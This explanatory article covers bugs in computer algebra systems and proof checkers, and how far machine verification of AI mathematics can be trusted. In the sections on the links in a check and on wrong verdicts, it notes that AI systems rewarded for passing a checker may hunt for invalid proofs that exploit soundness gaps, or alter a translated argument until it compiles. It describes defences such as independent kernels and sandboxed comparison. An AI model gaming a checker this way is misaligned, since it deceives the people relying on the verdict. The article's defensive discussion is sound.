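# When the Checking Software Is Wrong: Errors in Computer Algebra Systems and Proof Checkers, and Trust in AI Mathematics

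## How software checks AI mathematics, and where a check can fail

AI systems now produce mathematics faster than people can read it, and mathematicians increasingly use other software to check it. Some of these programs calculate, some search for solutions, and some check proofs step by step. All of them can contain errors. How far a verdict of "correct" can be trusted depends on which kind of program gave it and on what else had to work correctly.

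On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the spacing of the prime numbers. He made the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and released it only as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which people write proofs so that a program can check them. A written version would run to about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). One day after the release, too soon for anyone to have read all the code, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

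They had four reasons for confidence. The statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof file. Two separate tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the statement in Mathlib and found them identical. Finally, several proof-checking programs, written by different authors in different programming languages, accepted the exported file. None of this required anyone to follow the argument, and *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) observed that it doesn't explain the argument either.

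People who accept the result on these grounds are using tool-grounded oversight, which means judging an AI system's work by a tool's output instead of by reading the work themselves. They still choose the tool, decide what to check with it, and draw the conclusion.

Mathematicians relied on other people's checking long before they used software for it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a "trust bottleneck" in which no researcher can personally verify every result that new work needs, so researchers rely on authors they know and journals they trust. People disagree about whether software removes that dependence or only moves it. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes claims that Lean has verified but calls his belief "basically an appeal to authority". Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe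 a Machine-Checked Proof*, gave a more hopeful account, in which readers use their own understanding to come to trust a proof checker, and then believe the proof because the checker accepted it. Both can be right, since Pollack's account fits the few people who have read and understood a checking program, and Friedman's fits everyone else.

### The tools, and what each asks people to trust

The trusted base of an accepted result is everything that must work correctly for the result to be true. Its size varies enormously from tool to tool.

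A computer algebra system (CAS), such as Mathematica, Maple or SageMath, is software that computes with exact numbers and formulas. A user types in an integral or an equation and gets back an answer, usually without a proof that it is right. The trusted base is then every part of the program used in the calculation, along with any assumption the program made. Simplifying x/x to 1, for instance, assumes that x is not 0. *Design of Computer Algebra Systems*, published on Mathematics and Computation, complains that people expect correct answers from these systems but get no guarantee, and that the makers do not state the conditions under which answers hold. According to a later addition, Mathematica had probably fixed much of what the piece criticised. But fixing bugs does not supply the missing guarantee, and its absence is why an error as elementary as Mathematica's wrong determinants could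 reach users without warning.

A solver takes a list of constraints and answers yes if some choice of values satisfies them all, or no if none does. It may also stop without an answer. SAT solvers work with variables that are either true or false. SMT solvers, such as Z3, add arithmetic and other kinds of reasoning. The computer scientist Leonardo de Moura created Z3 before he started Lean in 2013. A yes normally comes with the values, so anyone can check it by substituting them into the constraints. If the solver answers no without a proof, the user has to trust the whole search.

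A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, is software that checks, step by step, a proof written in a formal language. Writing a definition, theorem or proof in such a language is called formalization. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Most of the code that a proof assistant uses to find proofs does not have to be trusted, because only a small part of the software, the kernel, decides whether a proof is accepted. *What is the kernel?* traces this arrangement to the "de Bruijn criterion", which requires the program to deliver the finished proof in a small, simple language that a small program can check, however complicated the search was. If a faulty search procedure produces an invalid proof, the kernel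 rejects it.

The kernel in *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a teaching example, is 234 lines of Python. Even in a program this short, the programmer had to close a gap. Python lets anyone define a new kind of object that compares as equal to everything, and a careless checker would have accepted such an object in place of any formula it needed. The kernel therefore accepts only objects of its own exact types.

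The last tool is the grader, a program that marks an AI system's answer right or wrong in a test or during training. It usually extracts the final answer from the system's text and compares it with a stored answer. The user trusts that the stored answer is correct and that the grader extracts and compares answers correctly. Such a grader does not examine the reasoning, so a lucky guess earns the same mark as a correct derivation.

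### Why checking can be easier than finding

Suppose a program reports that 91 is not prime. Without more information, anyone who doubts the report has to redo the work. If the program adds that 91 = 7 × 13, one multiplication confirms the answer, regardless of how the program found the factors or how many bugs it has. The two factors are a certificate, which is extra data delivered with an answer that lets a simpler program (or a person with a pencil) confirm it. This certificate saves more work when the numbers are larger. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but recovering them from the product is so hard that much of the internet's encryption has depended on it.

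A reader given only the claim "97 is prime" can check it by confirming that 2, 3, 5 and 7 don't divide 97, but this method is impractical for a number with hundreds of digits. A program can construct a certificate that a number is prime, which makes the claim quicker to check, but a computer algebra system (CAS) that only answers "true" hasn't provided one.

Claims that something does not exist are often hard for a reader to check. Take two constraints on true-or-false variables, "x or y" and "not x, or y". It is easy to see that setting y to true satisfies both. If we add a third constraint, "not y", no choice works, but a reader can confirm this only by going through the cases or following an argument that rules them out. The number of cases doubles with each variable, so two variables give four cases and a thousand give 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Pollack's example from research is Clement Lam's result that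 a certain finite pattern of points and lines, called a finite projective plane of order 10, does not exist. The result took several thousand hours of supercomputer time and many heavily optimised programs. Pollack wrote that readers of such a result have no way to apply their own intuition to it.

With a proof assistant, the formal proof can itself serve as the certificate. More than 700 people have contributed to Mathlib since 2017, by Hales's account, and it now holds 2.5 million lines. De Moura (2026) reported in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that one recent program can check all of it in about 100 seconds. Lean can export the finished proof as a file, which an independent checker, a second program written separately from Lean's own kernel, can also check.

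Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) argues that exporting a proof is not worthwhile, comparing it to towing a spare car everywhere in case the first one breaks down. It favors Robin Milner's older design, in which the programming language itself prevents any code outside the kernel from creating a theorem, so the program need not store the proof. Its author also knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a kernel had let through. That is a fair point about the record up to July 2026, but a weak argument against second checkers, which have had few chances to catch a false proof because false proofs rarely get past a kernel.

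### The links in a check

Whatever the tool, a verdict of "correct" justifies belief only if all of the following hold:

1. The formal statement is the intended one.
2. The input reached the tool unchanged.
3. The tool is correct.
4. The hardware and libraries beneath the tool work.
5. The person reads the output correctly.

**The statement.** Pollack split the problem of believing a machine-checked proof into two questions: "Is it a theorem?" and "What theorem is it?" A machine can answer the first but not the second, which requires comparing the formal statement with an idea in ordinary language. The formal statement is the theorem as written in the proof assistant's language, and it is faithful if it says what the ordinary-language theorem says. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives a two-line example of an unfaithful statement: for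 all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean compiles it, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

That slip is fairly safe because a false statement has no proof, so somebody will notice. Slips that make a statement trivially true are worse. If the statement had required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, it would be true because no such n exists, and a kernel would correctly accept a one-line proof of it. Buzzard finds that comparing the formal statement with the intended one is typically easy for someone who knows Lean. It gets hard when the library lacks the necessary definitions. For example, one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

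Even when a theorem is stated faithfully in Lean, a successful check does not show that the human author's written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until it compiles. The theorem is then proved, but by a different argument. They also show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose, which faithful translation requires, is in general harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a given program ever stops), which no program can solve. No translator can therefore be guaranteed to work on every text, though a competent reader may still be able to settle what one particular theorem means.

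A check can fail at the input because people and programs can read the same formula differently. Excel evaluates -2^2 as 4, and Mathematica evaluates it as −4. A proof checker works on a tree-like structure, while its user reads a string of characters, and Pollack warned that a user who does not understand how the two correspond has no reason to believe anything the checker reports. The risk is greater in Lean because users can add their own notation, which a hostile file could use to change what a theorem appears to state. To guard against this, Lean's reference manual recommends a tool called comparator. A person writes the intended statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox (a sealed-off part of the computer), exports it, rechecks it outside the sandbox, and confirms that the theorem proved matches the trusted one.

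A checker can itself have a fault that lets it accept a proof of a false statement, called a soundness bug. Running the same checker on another computer does not help, because the program still contains the bug. A different checker may help, and since October 2026 Lean has shipped with four besides its official kernel. One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that whatever it accepts is consistent, provided that set theory is. The official Lean kernel checked that proof, so trust in con-leche depends partly on the kernel. But con-leche's own logic can be at fault only if the kernel wrongly accepted this one proof or set theory is inconsistent.

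Even a perfectly designed checker depends on a compiler, a runtime system, a library for arithmetic on very large whole numbers, and physical memory. De Moura thinks the remaining danger in con-leche is most likely in these components, so the Lean developers also ship a version in Rust, a programming language with a different compiler. They also offer a build of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory instead of silently returning a wrong answer. Pollack judged it unlikely that a fault at this level would make a checker accept a bad proof, and "incredible" that independent platforms would produce the same error.

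A check can fail when the user misreads the software's output. When Lean accepts a theorem, two blue check marks appear beside it in the editor, even if the theorem depends on an earlier one whose proof is unfinished. To find out whether it does, the user has to ask Lean for the list of axioms behind the theorem and know which three are standard. Users can make a similar mistake with a solver if it runs out of time and they take that as a "no".

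### Two kinds of wrong verdict

A checker makes a false acceptance when it accepts a wrong result, and a false rejection when it rejects a correct one. For example, if the correct answer is 7, a grader that looks for that digit anywhere in a reply will also accept 17, while a grader written to match "1/2" may reject "0.5". People who oversee AI systems have more reason to fear false acceptances.

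Accepting a false proof tends to do more harm than refusing a correct one, partly because of how people respond. Someone whose correct proof is refused will usually complain, look into it or try again, and mostly loses time. An acceptance tends to end the inquiry, and other people start building on the result. In a proof assistant, a single accepted contradiction is enough to prove any statement, because in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes the soundness bug behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The same bug could have been used to "prove" any other statement.

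The right way to validate a proof also depends on who wrote it. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes between proofs written by the user, by a trusted colleague, and by someone trying to deceive. An honest author hits a gap in the checker only by accident. An AI system that makes thousands of attempts, and is rewarded when one passes, is searching for anything the checker accepts, including invalid proofs that exploit a gap. Lean's developers therefore put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones, and recommend the strictest checks for high-risk cases such as proof competitions with large rewards and unaligned AI. So far this is mostly a precaution. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the building of con-leche, wrote in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without someone asking it to.

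## Mathematica's wrong determinants and the SageMath developers' reply

The error in Mathematica's determinants came to light because two colleagues happened to use different software. Durán, Pérez and Varona (2013), in *Misfortunes of a mathematicians' trio using Computer Algebra Systems*, describe trying to extend a theorem that Karlin and Szegő published in the early 1960s. It concerns orthogonal polynomials, which come in a sequence with one polynomial of each degree. Evaluating an even number of consecutive polynomials at the same number of consecutive points from a fixed list gives a square table of values, or matrix. Karlin and Szegő proved that the determinant of this matrix, a number calculated by multiplying, adding and subtracting its entries, is positive. The three mathematicians conjectured that something similar holds for some choices of polynomials that are not consecutive.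 They couldn't prove it, so they also searched for counterexamples, since one negative determinant would be enough to refute a conjecture.

The three mathematicians chose examples that used only integers, which ruled out rounding errors, so they trusted the results completely. One of them searched with Mathematica and found counterexamples. Another recomputed them in Maple and found that they were not counterexamples. The three reworked their algorithms from scratch, but the two programs still disagreed. Then the Mathematica user found "counterexamples" to the theorem of Karlin and Szegő itself, and noticed that the same input could give different outputs. A proved theorem has no counterexamples and a matrix has only one determinant, so the fault had to be in Mathematica. If all three had used Mathematica, they might have given up a conjecture because of false counterexamples.

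### A test anyone could run

Their own problem was too complicated to convince others that Mathematica was getting integer arithmetic wrong, so they looked for a simpler example. They started with a 14 × 14 matrix of random integers between −99 and 99 and multiplied each column by a different power of 10, from 10¹²³ for the first column to 10¹⁴¹² for the last. They then added a random integer between −999 and 999 to every entry, so that the entries wouldn't all end in long rows of zeros, and computed the determinant twice in Mathematica.

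For the matrix printed in the paper, Mathematica first returned about −3.26 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸ and then −8.16 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸. Maple and SageMath both gave about 1.95 × 10⁹⁷⁶². Mathematica's answers had the wrong sign and were more than a million times too large in absolute value.

They were not random, however. The first wrong answer is −1,672,467 times the true determinant and the second is 2.5 times the first, to every digit printed. A similar pattern appears in *The Misfortunes of a Trio of Mathematicians Using Computer Algebra Systems* (2014), a discussion on Wolfram's user forum. David Park, a Mathematica user, got two wrong values there for another matrix, which work out at 427,323 and 854,646 times the true one. He found the true value crudely, by cutting every entry to ten digits before taking the determinant. He got the same number by having Mathematica invert the matrix and divide 1 by the determinant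 of the inverse. So the program could calculate the right answer, and a rough estimate was enough to show that the other values were wrong.

### A typo and a deeper bug

Durán and his co-authors reported the error to Wolfram Research, the maker of Mathematica, on October 7, 2013. The company replied that it was "a serious mistake" and that the developers had the details. By June 2014 nothing had changed. Durán, Pérez and Varona tried version 10, released that summer, and described the results in *The Misfortunes of a Trio of Mathematicians Using Computer Algebra Systems*, their longer account in the November 2014 *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. The random recipe no longer produced errors. Matrices closer to their research, whose entries came from evaluating polynomials with whole-number coefficients, still did, and repeating the calculation still often changed the answer.

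Daniel Lichtblau, a Wolfram developer who stressed that he was speaking only for himself, explained on the forum that the October 2013 example had led the developers to a typo, which they corrected in version 10.0.0. There was also a deeper bug, which that example did not trigger. The developers learned of it in August 2014, when the three mathematicians sent new examples, and the correction reached users in version 10.0.2, more than a year after the first report. In the meantime, another forum user had run the published recipe ten times in version 10.0.1 and got matching answers every time. The recipe could detect only the typo, so these results did not show whether the deeper bug had been fixed.

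The two sides disagree about when the error first appeared. Durán and colleagues found it in version 8, released in November 2010, and in every later version up to 9.0.1, on both Mac and Windows, but not in versions 6 and 7. Lichtblau wrote that it began in version 9, when Mathematica switched to a newer and generally faster method. The mathematicians' account is more convincing because they had run version 8 and he mentioned no test of it. If they are right, Mathematica users could get wrong determinants for about four years.

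### Wrong integrals and a contradiction

The *Notices* article reports four more wrong answers, none of which involves long numbers. In one, Mathematica gave 0.88 + 1.17*i* for the integral of √((2t)² + (4 − 3t²)²) from 0 to 2. The function is real and positive, so its integral cannot have an imaginary part. The real part is also wrong. The function never falls below 2.2, so its integral must exceed 4.4.

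Mathematica computes an integral like this by finding an antiderivative, a formula whose rate of change is the given function, and subtracting its value at one end from its value at the other. The method fails if the antiderivative jumps between the two ends. Here the formula contains elliptic functions, and Lichtblau called the search for jumps in such formulas "borderline hopeless". The developers had already changed the next version to return this integral unevaluated. The change also stopped Mathematica from evaluating the same integral from 0 to 1, which it had been getting right.

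For the integral of e^(−pt) sinh³t from 0 to infinity, Mathematica gave 6/(9 − 10p² + p⁴), on the condition that p lies between 0 and 1. The formula is right, but the integral is finite only when p is greater than 3, because sinh³t grows like e^(3t)/8 for large t. A user who trusted Mathematica's condition and set p = 1/2 would get 0.91 for an integral that is infinite. Lichtblau traced this to a simple bug, and the version in development gave the right condition.

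The next example is the integral of |e^(2πix) + e^(2πiy)| over the square where x and y both run from 0 to 1. The article says that Mathematica and Maple both returned 0, which is impossible for a function that is positive almost everywhere. The true value takes only a few lines to find by hand. Dividing by e^(2πiy), a number of size 1, does not change the absolute value, and 1 + e^(iθ) equals 2cos(θ/2) times a number of size 1. Therefore

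|e^(2πix) + e^(2πiy)| = |1 + e^(2πi(x−y))| = 2|cos π(x−y)|.

Now hold y fixed and write u for x − y. As x runs from 0 to 1, u covers an interval of length 1. Since |cos πu| repeats itself after every interval of length 1, it doesn't matter which one we use. Between −1/2 and 1/2 the cosine is never negative, so the bars can go, and the integral over x is

∫ 2cos πu du = (2/π)(sin(π/2) − sin(−π/2)) = 4/π.

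This does not depend on y, so integrating over y leaves it at 4/π, or about 1.27.

A Maple user complained that the article printed only the Mathematica command for this integral. The user's own direct attempts in Maple failed too, but Maple gave 4/π after the user made it rewrite the function as √(2 + 2cos(2πx − 2πy)). Lichtblau got 4/π from Mathematica by telling it in advance that y lies between 0 and 1. Both programs could therefore do the integral with help from someone who had reason to doubt the zero. In December 1998, Douglas Meade reported that a nearly identical double integral made an older version of Maple stop with an error message, which at least made the failure obvious. His report is now filed under *bug in integration 3, Maple 5 to Maple 6*.

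The last example concerns the 3-j symbols, numbers that physicists use to combine angular momenta in quantum mechanics. Mathematica gave 0 as the general value of the symbol with top row r, s + 1, s and bottom row 0, 0, 0, but it gave √(2/15) for r = 1 and s = 1. These answers contradict each other, and the general one is wrong. A symbol with zeros in its bottom row must be 0 if its top row adds up to an odd number, but here the top row is 1, 2, 1, which adds up to 4.

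Durán and colleagues argued that authors who report a computation should explain why they believe the result, for instance because two methods gave the same answer. If a result is hard to verify without a computer, authors should use at least two computer algebra systems. Vendors should publish lists of known bugs, as free software projects do, and should answer the people who report them. Durán and colleagues also objected that users of commercial systems cannot read the code to find out what went wrong. In response to the general worry, Andre Kuzniarek, also of Wolfram, cited millions of automatic tests for every version, but those tests had missed the wrong determinants.

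### The comparison that SageMath's developers chose

SageMath, or Sage, is a free system whose code anyone can read. It combines many existing libraries, including Maxima for integrals and PARI for number theory. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Demeyer, Stein and Whitcher (2016) replied to the *Notices* article on Sage's behalf. They pointed out that Sage evaluates the published determinant correctly, but agreed that open code has errors too. They described a determinant bug in Sage to show how an open project deals with errors.

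In January 2013 a user found that Sage 5.6 never finished computing the determinant of a large matrix of whole numbers. The report became number 14032 on Sage's public bug list. Other methods for determinants still worked, so the developers suspected the one that Sage used for matrices larger than 50 × 50. To get most of the determinant, that method picks a random list v of whole numbers and solves the system of equations Ax = v, where A is the matrix. The solutions are fractions, and the least common multiple d of their denominators always divides the determinant. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix with 2s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere has determinant 4. If v is (1, 1), the solution is (1/2, 1/2), so d is 2 and a factor of 2 is still missing. For most large matrices the missing factor is tiny, and the program finds it by computing the determinant's remainder when divided by each of a few primes.

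Demeyer found that the failure affected only matrices from 51 × 51 to 63 × 63. Sage picked primes above about 8.4 million for those sizes. After a recent change elsewhere in the code, Sage handled such primes by calling its general determinant function, which called the remainder function, which called the determinant function again, causing infinite recursion. Demeyer fixed this, and another developer approved the fix two days after the report. The fix reached users in Sage 5.7 within a month. Demeyer also added a test on random matrices up to 80 × 80, and Sage now also checks that the determinant of A² is the square of the determinant of A.

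The account may also explain why Mathematica's wrong answers were multiples of the true determinant. If a program finds d correctly but gets the small missing factor wrong, its answer will be a simple multiple of the true determinant, such as 427,323 or −4,181,167.5 times its value. Lichtblau did not say which newer method Mathematica had adopted, so this is only a guess from the numbers.

As a reply to the *Notices* article, though, the comparison makes Sage look better than it should. A program that never finishes has plainly failed, and it gives no answer that anyone could publish. The complaint was that Mathematica gave wrong answers that looked right. Sage has given plenty of those too, and its public records show how long some of these errors lasted.

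### Wrong answers from Sage

In October 2014, just before the *Notices* article appeared, jllb (2014) reported in *integral should not be zero* that Sage gave 0 for the integral of √((cos x − 1)² + sin²x) from 0 to 2π. The function equals |e^(ix) − 1| and is closely related to the article's double integral. The correct answer is 8, which Sage's own numerical integration gave. The same day, kcrisman showed that Maxima by itself also gave 8, and that the zero came from abs_integrate, an add-on for integrals with absolute values. The report to Maxima's developers, *Yet another abs_integrate problem* (kcrisman, 2014), stayed open until November 2021. In August 2020, Guth (2020) still got 0 from Sage, and the developer Dima Pasechnik replied that this was "a well-known bug" and gave a setting that avoided it.

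The error was older than Sage. The function simplifies to √(2 − 2cos x), and Staerk (1990), in *Integrate?*, had found that Mathematica 1.2 gave 0 for its exact integral and 8 for the numerical one. In the same discussion Golden (1990), a developer of MACSYMA, the system from which Maxima descends, admitted that MACSYMA also gave 0 and showed how. Its antiderivative was a complicated expression that simplifies to −4|cos(x/2)|. The derivative of this expression is 2sin(x/2) up to x = π, which is correct, but has the wrong sign after π. The expression equals −4 at both ends of the interval, so subtracting gives 0, although each half of the interval contributes 4 and the correct integral is 8. When rewolf (2018), in *integrate sqrt(1-cos(x)), integr.interval from 0 to 2*pi*, reported a wrong zero for √(1 − cos x) in Sage, Maxima's antiderivative still had the form that Golden had printed 28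 years earlier.

Many of these errors come from simplifying the square root of a² to a instead of |a|, which gives the wrong sign whenever a is negative. William Stein, who co-wrote the reply to the *Notices* article, ran into this in *blatantly wrong symbolic integral (via maxima)* (2015), where Sage had integrated a function without its absolute value. Jung (2020), in *Counterexample of Fubini*, asked Sage for the double integral of |(x² − y²)/(x² + y²)²| over the unit square and got −π/4, even though the function is never negative. Ignoring the absolute value gives −π/4, but the correct answer is infinity.

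The replies to Jung exposed a weakness in how Sage uses its components. Sage tries Maxima first and turns to two other integrators, Giac and SymPy, if Maxima reports an error. If Maxima returns a wrong formula, it reports no error, so Sage passes the formula on. Sébastien Labbé suggested that a library that gives wrong answers should not come first. Emmanuel Charpentier answered with an integral that Maxima solved at once but SymPy never finished.

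Varona, who wrote the *Notices* article with two others, later found an error in Sage too. In *Bug in integrals*, Varona (2021) took the function (x + sin 3x)e^(−3ix), multiplied out the brackets, and asked Sage to integrate the difference between the two forms from 0 to 2π. They are equal, so the answer should have been 0, but Sage gave *i*π. Within a day Charpentier had run the corresponding indefinite integral through the five integrators available in Sage. All but Maxima returned 0, so Varona could name the faulty component in a bug report.

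Sage's developers have often had a better defence against PARI's errors, because they run thousands of small calculations with known answers whenever they prepare a new version. Marks (2020), in *Sage 9.0 source build hyperelliptic_curves error*, reports that two of these tests failed during a build of Sage. PARI had computed a polynomial that encodes how many points a curve has over finite number systems, and one coefficient was 731 instead of 2. A theorem of André Weil limits that coefficient to less than 14 in size, so 731 was impossible. The wrong coefficients differ from the right ones by powers of 3 (731 − 2 is 3⁶), which suggests that PARI had found each coefficient correctly up to a multiple of a power of 3 and then chosen the wrong candidate. PARI's developers had already corrected the bug in version 2.11.2.

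Sage's tests caught another PARI error before release. Demeyer (2018), in *Please test pari-2.11.1 prerelease 1*, told PARI's developers that a function in the trial version returned x where the previous version had correctly returned 0, and that various Sage tests were failing as a result. Rojas (2020), in *[pari] wrong answers in bnfisunit*, later found that PARI 2.11.3 gave wrong answers that the developers had already corrected in their working copy but had apparently forgotten to correct in the released version. The maintainers of Arch Linux, a free operating system, patched their own copy of PARI the next day.

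An incomplete list can be harder to recognise than a wrong number. Roel (2014), in *procedure integralpoints produces wrong answer*, asked Sage for all whole-number solutions of y² = x³ − 4627x + 13870. Sage listed 58, but there are at least 60. Anyone can confirm the missing pair, at x = 1,676,505,139,935, by substitution, but nothing in Sage's list suggests that it is incomplete. Roel, misled by a message that Sage printed, blamed an earlier step of the calculation. Nearly three years later John Cremona, who helped write this part of Sage, replied that the real cause was insufficient numerical precision and that the coming release would include the missing points.

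### Whether open code finds errors sooner

Users found these errors when they saw an answer that could not be right, or an automatic test caught them. Nobody found one by reading source code. Mathematica's users noticed its errors in the same way. In this small sample, open code helped most after someone had noticed a problem. Outsiders could run Sage's components separately and name the faulty one within a day, whereas the three mathematicians could only send Wolfram examples and wait. They waited more than a year, and had to send a second set of examples before the developers found the deeper bug.

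The error in abs_integrate lasted seven years after kcrisman identified it. Mathematica had given the same wrong zero in 1990, but by 2018 it returned the right value for the closely related integral, while Sage did not. The two systems' repair speeds can't be compared fairly, because Sage's old bugs are on public record and Wolfram publishes no comparable list. Users still find wrong zeros in Mathematica. Jasinski reported one for an integral whose value is about 0.72. Version 12.0 had got it right, and version 15 returns it unevaluated. A user in the same thread got 0 from version 15 after a change of variables in another integral, whose value is 2/3.

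One way open code helps find errors sooner is through reuse. Because PARI is free to build into other programs, Sage's tests also test PARI, and they caught the error in the trial version before PARI's developers released it. Reuse also spreads errors, since any fault in Maxima's integrator can become a fault in Sage. Sage's developers also introduced some faults themselves, such as the one in *Indefinite integral is incorrect* (2018), which a developer judged specific to Sage.

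### When two systems agree on a wrong answer

The advice to use two systems worked for the people who gave it, and it has worked elsewhere. A mathematician who refereed Sage's code for finding whole-number points on curves compared its answers with those of Magma, a separately written commercial system. According to *Integer points of an elliptic curve* (2015), the comparison uncovered numerous bugs in Magma, which its developers then corrected.

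Agreement between two systems is weaker evidence when they share components. Suppose two programs each get one problem in a thousand wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will fail on about one problem in a million, and even then they will usually give different wrong answers. If their errors all come from a component they share, both will fail on the same one problem in a thousand and give the same wrong answer. Sage can call Maxima to compute integrals, so checking a Sage integral in Maxima may run the same code twice.

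Users do not always know which component they are using. For years MATLAB, a widely used program for numerical work, relied on Maple for exact algebra, so comparing the two was not an independent check. In 2008 its makers replaced Maple with another engine, MuPAD. *Are computer algebra bugs good for us?* (2008) reports that the new version gave x = 0 as the solution to x^(5/2) + x^(1/2) = 42, although the left side is 0 when x = 0. The previous version had correctly given 4.37 and two complex solutions. An employee of MATLAB's maker at first blamed Maple for the error.

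Programs with no known common code can also give the same wrong answer, if both mishandle the same mathematical difficulty. In 1990, Mathematica and MACSYMA both returned 0 for an integral equal to 8. The *Notices* article itself reports that Mathematica and Maple both returned 0 for the double integral that equals 4/π, so a reader who followed the advice to use two systems would have seen them agree on a wrong answer.

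Checking with a different method would have caught both errors. Numerical integration adds up values of the function and needs no antiderivative, so it avoids the step at which the exact methods fail. Staerk used it in the same copy of Mathematica that had just given him 0, and got 8. A guide for Maple users, *Errors in symbolic integration*, recommends comparing the numerical and exact results for integrals between two limits. For antiderivatives, it recommends differentiating the answer and comparing the result with the original function. That check has to cover the whole interval, because MACSYMA's antiderivative would have passed at every point below π.

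Neither check helps with a list of solutions like the one Roel got from Sage. Finding a solution that is not on the list proves the list is incomplete, but two programs that both find 58 solutions may have missed the same two.

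## Maple and Mathematica tested against a reference library

To measure how often a computer algebra system (CAS) is wrong, someone has to run it on thousands of problems with known answers, because the errors users find by chance don't show the overall rate. *Comparative Verification of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions* (Greiner-Petter, Cohl and colleagues, 2022) took its answers from that library, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes online. The library collects formulas for functions common in physics and engineering, such as Bessel functions and the gamma function. Its editors check each chapter carefully and publish corrections.

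### From 9,977 formulas to 1,784 failures

The September 2021 version contained 9,977 formulas. They are written in LaTeX, a typesetting language that mainly records how a formula looks, so a program has to work out what each one means before Maple or Mathematica can evaluate it. The library's editors make this easier by marking many functions with commands that identify them, and the team's translation program, LaCASt, relies on these commands.

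The team's software first split up lines that make several statements. For example, a = b = c became two cases, a = b and b = c. This produced 10,930 cases. The software discarded 4,307 that it could not test reliably, such as approximations and formulas containing "...", which left 6,623. LaCASt translated 4,713 of these for Mathematica and 4,114 for Maple. Most of the others used functions it had no translation rule for.

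In the symbolic test, each system tried to simplify the difference between the two sides of a formula to 0. Each succeeded for about 26% of the formulas translated for it. The remaining formulas were not necessarily wrong, because no method can simplify every expression that equals 0.

The team then tested the remaining formulas numerically. For most variables they used the same ten values: ±1/2, ±3/2, ±2 and four complex numbers. A formula with two such variables had 100 combinations, and the software dropped any that broke the formula's stated conditions. A formula passed only if its two sides agreed to within 0.001 for every combination tried.

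| | Mathematica | Maple |
|---|---|---|
| Translated | 4,713 | 4,114 |
| Confirmed symbolically | 1,235 (26.2%) | 1,084 (26.3%) |
| Tested numerically | 3,474 | 2,618 |
| Confirmed numerically | 784 (22.6%) | 698 (26.7%) |

The two tests together confirmed about 43% of the translated formulas in each system. In Mathematica, 655 numerical tests ran out of time, 180 stopped with an error, and 1,784 failed. If every failure were a bug, Mathematica would be wrong about more than a third of the formulas it received.

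### Why most failures were not bugs

To check how reliable a failed numerical test was, Greiner-Petter and colleagues ran the test on the 1,235 formulas that Mathematica had already confirmed symbolically. All of them should have passed, but 94 failed. Mathematica returned "Indeterminate" in 74 of these cases and infinity in 5, because the test had used values where the formula is undefined. Two of the other 15 cases were the same formula, leaving 14. For 12 of them, the library stated a necessary condition in the surrounding text but not in the machine-readable box attached to the formula, so the software tested values that the formula does not cover. Only the last two exposed a bug in how Mathematica handles answers that hold under a condition.

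The team concluded that the numerical test was reliable "at least for relatively simple cases". They attributed most of the 1,784 failures to the same missing conditions and to branch cuts, but gave no count for each cause. That explanation is plausible but less certain than the result for the 94, because the 1,784 include formulas too complicated for Mathematica to simplify. In 691 of the 1,784 failures, the two sides of the formula agreed for at least one combination of values. Either a missing condition or a bug that affects only some values would explain that.

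Branch cuts arise because some functions have several possible values. Infinitely many angles have a cotangent of −1/2, so a program that computes the inverse function, arccot, has to pick one. Maple gives arccot(−1/2) as about 2.03 and Mathematica gives about −1.11. Both are correct, and they differ by π. A branch cut is a line in the complex plane where the chosen value jumps, and different systems can put it in different places. The library explains its choices in the text but not in the machine-readable boxes. A formula that is true with the library's choices can therefore fail with Mathematica's, even though neither the library nor Mathematica contains an error.

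### Errors in the systems, the library and the translation

The comparison uncovered real bugs. Mathematica correctly handled an integral in one formula when the team entered 3/2 for the variables, but crashed when they entered 1.5. Wolfram's developers traced the fault to a version released in March 2016 and corrected it in November 2020.

Earlier work with LaCASt had found that Maple 2016's command for simplifying expressions returned 0 for the nth derivative of e^(z²) erfc(z), where erfc is a function from statistics. This is wrong even for n = 0, when the expression is left undifferentiated and equals 1 at z = 0. Maplesoft, Maple's maker, confirmed the bug. Maple 2020 gave a long formula instead, but its numerical values were off by more than 1 when |z| exceeded 4, possibly because of rounding.

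The library had errors too. *Automated Symbolic and Numerical Testing of DLMF Formulae using Computer Algebra Systems* (Cohl, Schubotz and Greiner, 2018), an earlier study by the same project, tested part of the library with Maple and found a wrong sign in a formula for a Legendre function. The printed handbook of 2010 contained the same mistake, and the editors corrected the online version in September 2017. The 2022 comparison found no further error that serious, but it found wrong or missing conditions and two groups of symbols that the library had mislabelled as Legendre functions since 2010.

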